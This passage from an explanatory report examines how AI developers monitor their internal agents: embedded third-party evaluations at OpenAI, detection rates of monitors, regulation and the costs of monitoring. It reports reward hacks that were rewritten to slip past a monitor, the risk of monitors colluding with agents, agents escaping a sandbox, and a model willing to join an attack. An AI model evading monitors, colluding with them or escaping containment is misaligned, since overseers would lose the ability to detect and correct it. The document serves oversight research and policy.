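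OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

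The fourth is Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- Does training reward subversion?
- Can tests bring it out?
- Does it happen when OpenAI's staff use the models?
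- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the summer pilot because readers will be able to learn what the evaluators could not examine.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list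 contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The restrictions still matter, particularly for monitoring. OpenAI's staff mishandled warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and an evaluator who can inspect the monitor but not staff messages would have trouble finding such a failure.

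### Monitors built from the developer's own models

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how developers usually monitor the agents they use internally. Separate AI models read transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers decide what to do about it. This offline monitoring does not delay the agent, so damage may occur before anyone reads the transcript. To rely on it, a developer needs evidence that the monitor covers the activity that matters, can recognise misconduct, and can be trusted to report it.

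Coverage is the simplest of these to check, and the visits to Anthropic and OpenAI both found gaps in it. How well a monitor recognises misconduct depends on what it can read and how hard the agent tries to hide. In METR tests cited by Charnock and colleagues, monitors caught an average of 52 per cent of misconduct without access to agents' reasoning and 80 per cent with it. Anthropic found that its training monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent of known reward hacks. When it let a model read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite detected hacks, about 40 per cent of the hacks tested this way fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically adversarial, which is reasonable, since agents do not normally see their monitor's verdicts. The drop still shows that a good detection rate depends heavily on the agent not adapting to the monitor.

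Some systems filter flagged cases again before a person sees them, and these later filters may discard a real case. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which models summarise flagged cases and people review them. It has also sometimes updated its filters without measuring how many real cases the new version would lose.

Trust is the hardest to establish, because the monitor is often another model from the same developer. It may share the agent's blind spots, just as agents running the same model tended to fail on the same tasks in tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Worse, the monitor could collude with the agent, meaning that it would detect misconduct but let it pass. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, warn that heavy use of models to score other models in training makes the scorers more likely to help conceal misalignment. They give no example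 from a working product.

Blind spots in testing can be serious on their own. Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, even though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators can measure blind spots by planting known misconduct in transcripts and counting how much of it the monitor flags. This works less well for detecting collusion, because a monitor that recognises the test could behave properly during it. A monitor from another company should be less likely to share the agent's weaknesses or to favour it, but the developer would have to show its most sensitive records to a competitor's model. Human evaluators could avoid that problem by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but they could cover only a tiny part of the traffic.

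### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to monitor the systems after sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

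Even then, Article 72 will not apply to many of the agents that have caused problems. A programming agent is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. The duty also covers only systems on the market, so it would not have applied to the internal evaluations in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the models themselves, and developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing the most serious risks continuously over a model's life, including after release, and to ensuring that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Those outsiders could do much of this work remotely, so the Code does not guarantee that anyone will inspect the developer's monitors from the inside.

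Two American states have rules that apply more directly to the developer's own conduct. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its main section. That section requires a developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. An auditor could presumably confirm that a company had met this requirement without measuring its monitors' miss rate.

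California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency services office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence for these assessments.

The US federal government has issued guidance but imposes no comparable duty on developers. The report by Rao and colleagues, from a centre within the US standards agency NIST, lists obstacles to monitoring identified in workshops and published papers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements help fulfil that pledge.

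### Whether monitoring can keep up

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that regulators assume a monitoring capacity that most companies lack. They cite figures showing that the share of agents' tools able to take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. Their main example is a bank that uses agents to check the identities and credit histories of new clients.

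The bank would first have to store the evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to keep every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, though they do not give a price. The bank would also have to pay for the computing power the monitor uses. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for forbidden content, at first added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1 per cent by giving all traffic a light check and using the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. A monitor for agents might not save as much, because a light check of single steps can miss a harmful plan.

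Human review is likely to be the tightest limit on monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71 per cent report burnout. Suppose the bank's agents make 200,000 acceptable tool calls a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of them. If each of the 4,000 false alarms took five minutes to review, the bank would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. At the 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would need about eight. Judging whether an agent treated a client unfairly also takes more expertise than closing a routine security alert.

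The records may also be split among the bank, the company that supplies the model and the vendors of the agent's tools. After Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI took four days to link the breach to its own agents. The same difficulty arises under Article 72, because a provider may need data from the businesses that use its system. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agent records, with privacy protections built in, but expect it to take time.

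In the meantime, they advise companies to match monitoring to risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. This fits the proportionality rule in Article 72, so the law does not seem to require the exhaustive logging that they consider impractical.

The approach depends on ranking the risks correctly. The evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face should have ranked near the top, yet OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover them. Rankings can also go out of date when an agent gains a new tool or permission, so a company would need to redo them each time.

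Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest learning from network security, where companies sometimes record only one data packet in 1,000. Such sampling is better for estimating overall traffic than for detecting rare misconduct. If the bank kept one tool call in 1,000 at random, it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping all three steps of a password leak. Keeping one complete run in 1,000 would preserve the order of the steps, but the bank would still miss 999 leaks in 1,000. The bank would need a full record of the actions of any agent that can do serious damage, even if it discarded most of the agent's reasoning.

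Some critics would rather restrict agents in advance with sandboxes and narrow permissions than monitor them while they work. A read-only token prevents unforeseen deletions as well as foreseen ones, so Srikumar and Nguyen's reply that restrictions only stop predicted failures is not quite right. Restrictions also reduce the activity that needs monitoring, as Codex's sandbox does by keeping most actions from reaching its reviewer. Monitoring is still necessary, however, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox meant to contain them.

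The cost argument is more persuasive for a bank or hospital than for the largest AI developers. Those developers do save money by using weaker monitors on much of their traffic. But Anthropic took less than a day to close one of the gaps Rein found, which suggests the gap remained because nobody had noticed it, not because fixing it was too expensive.
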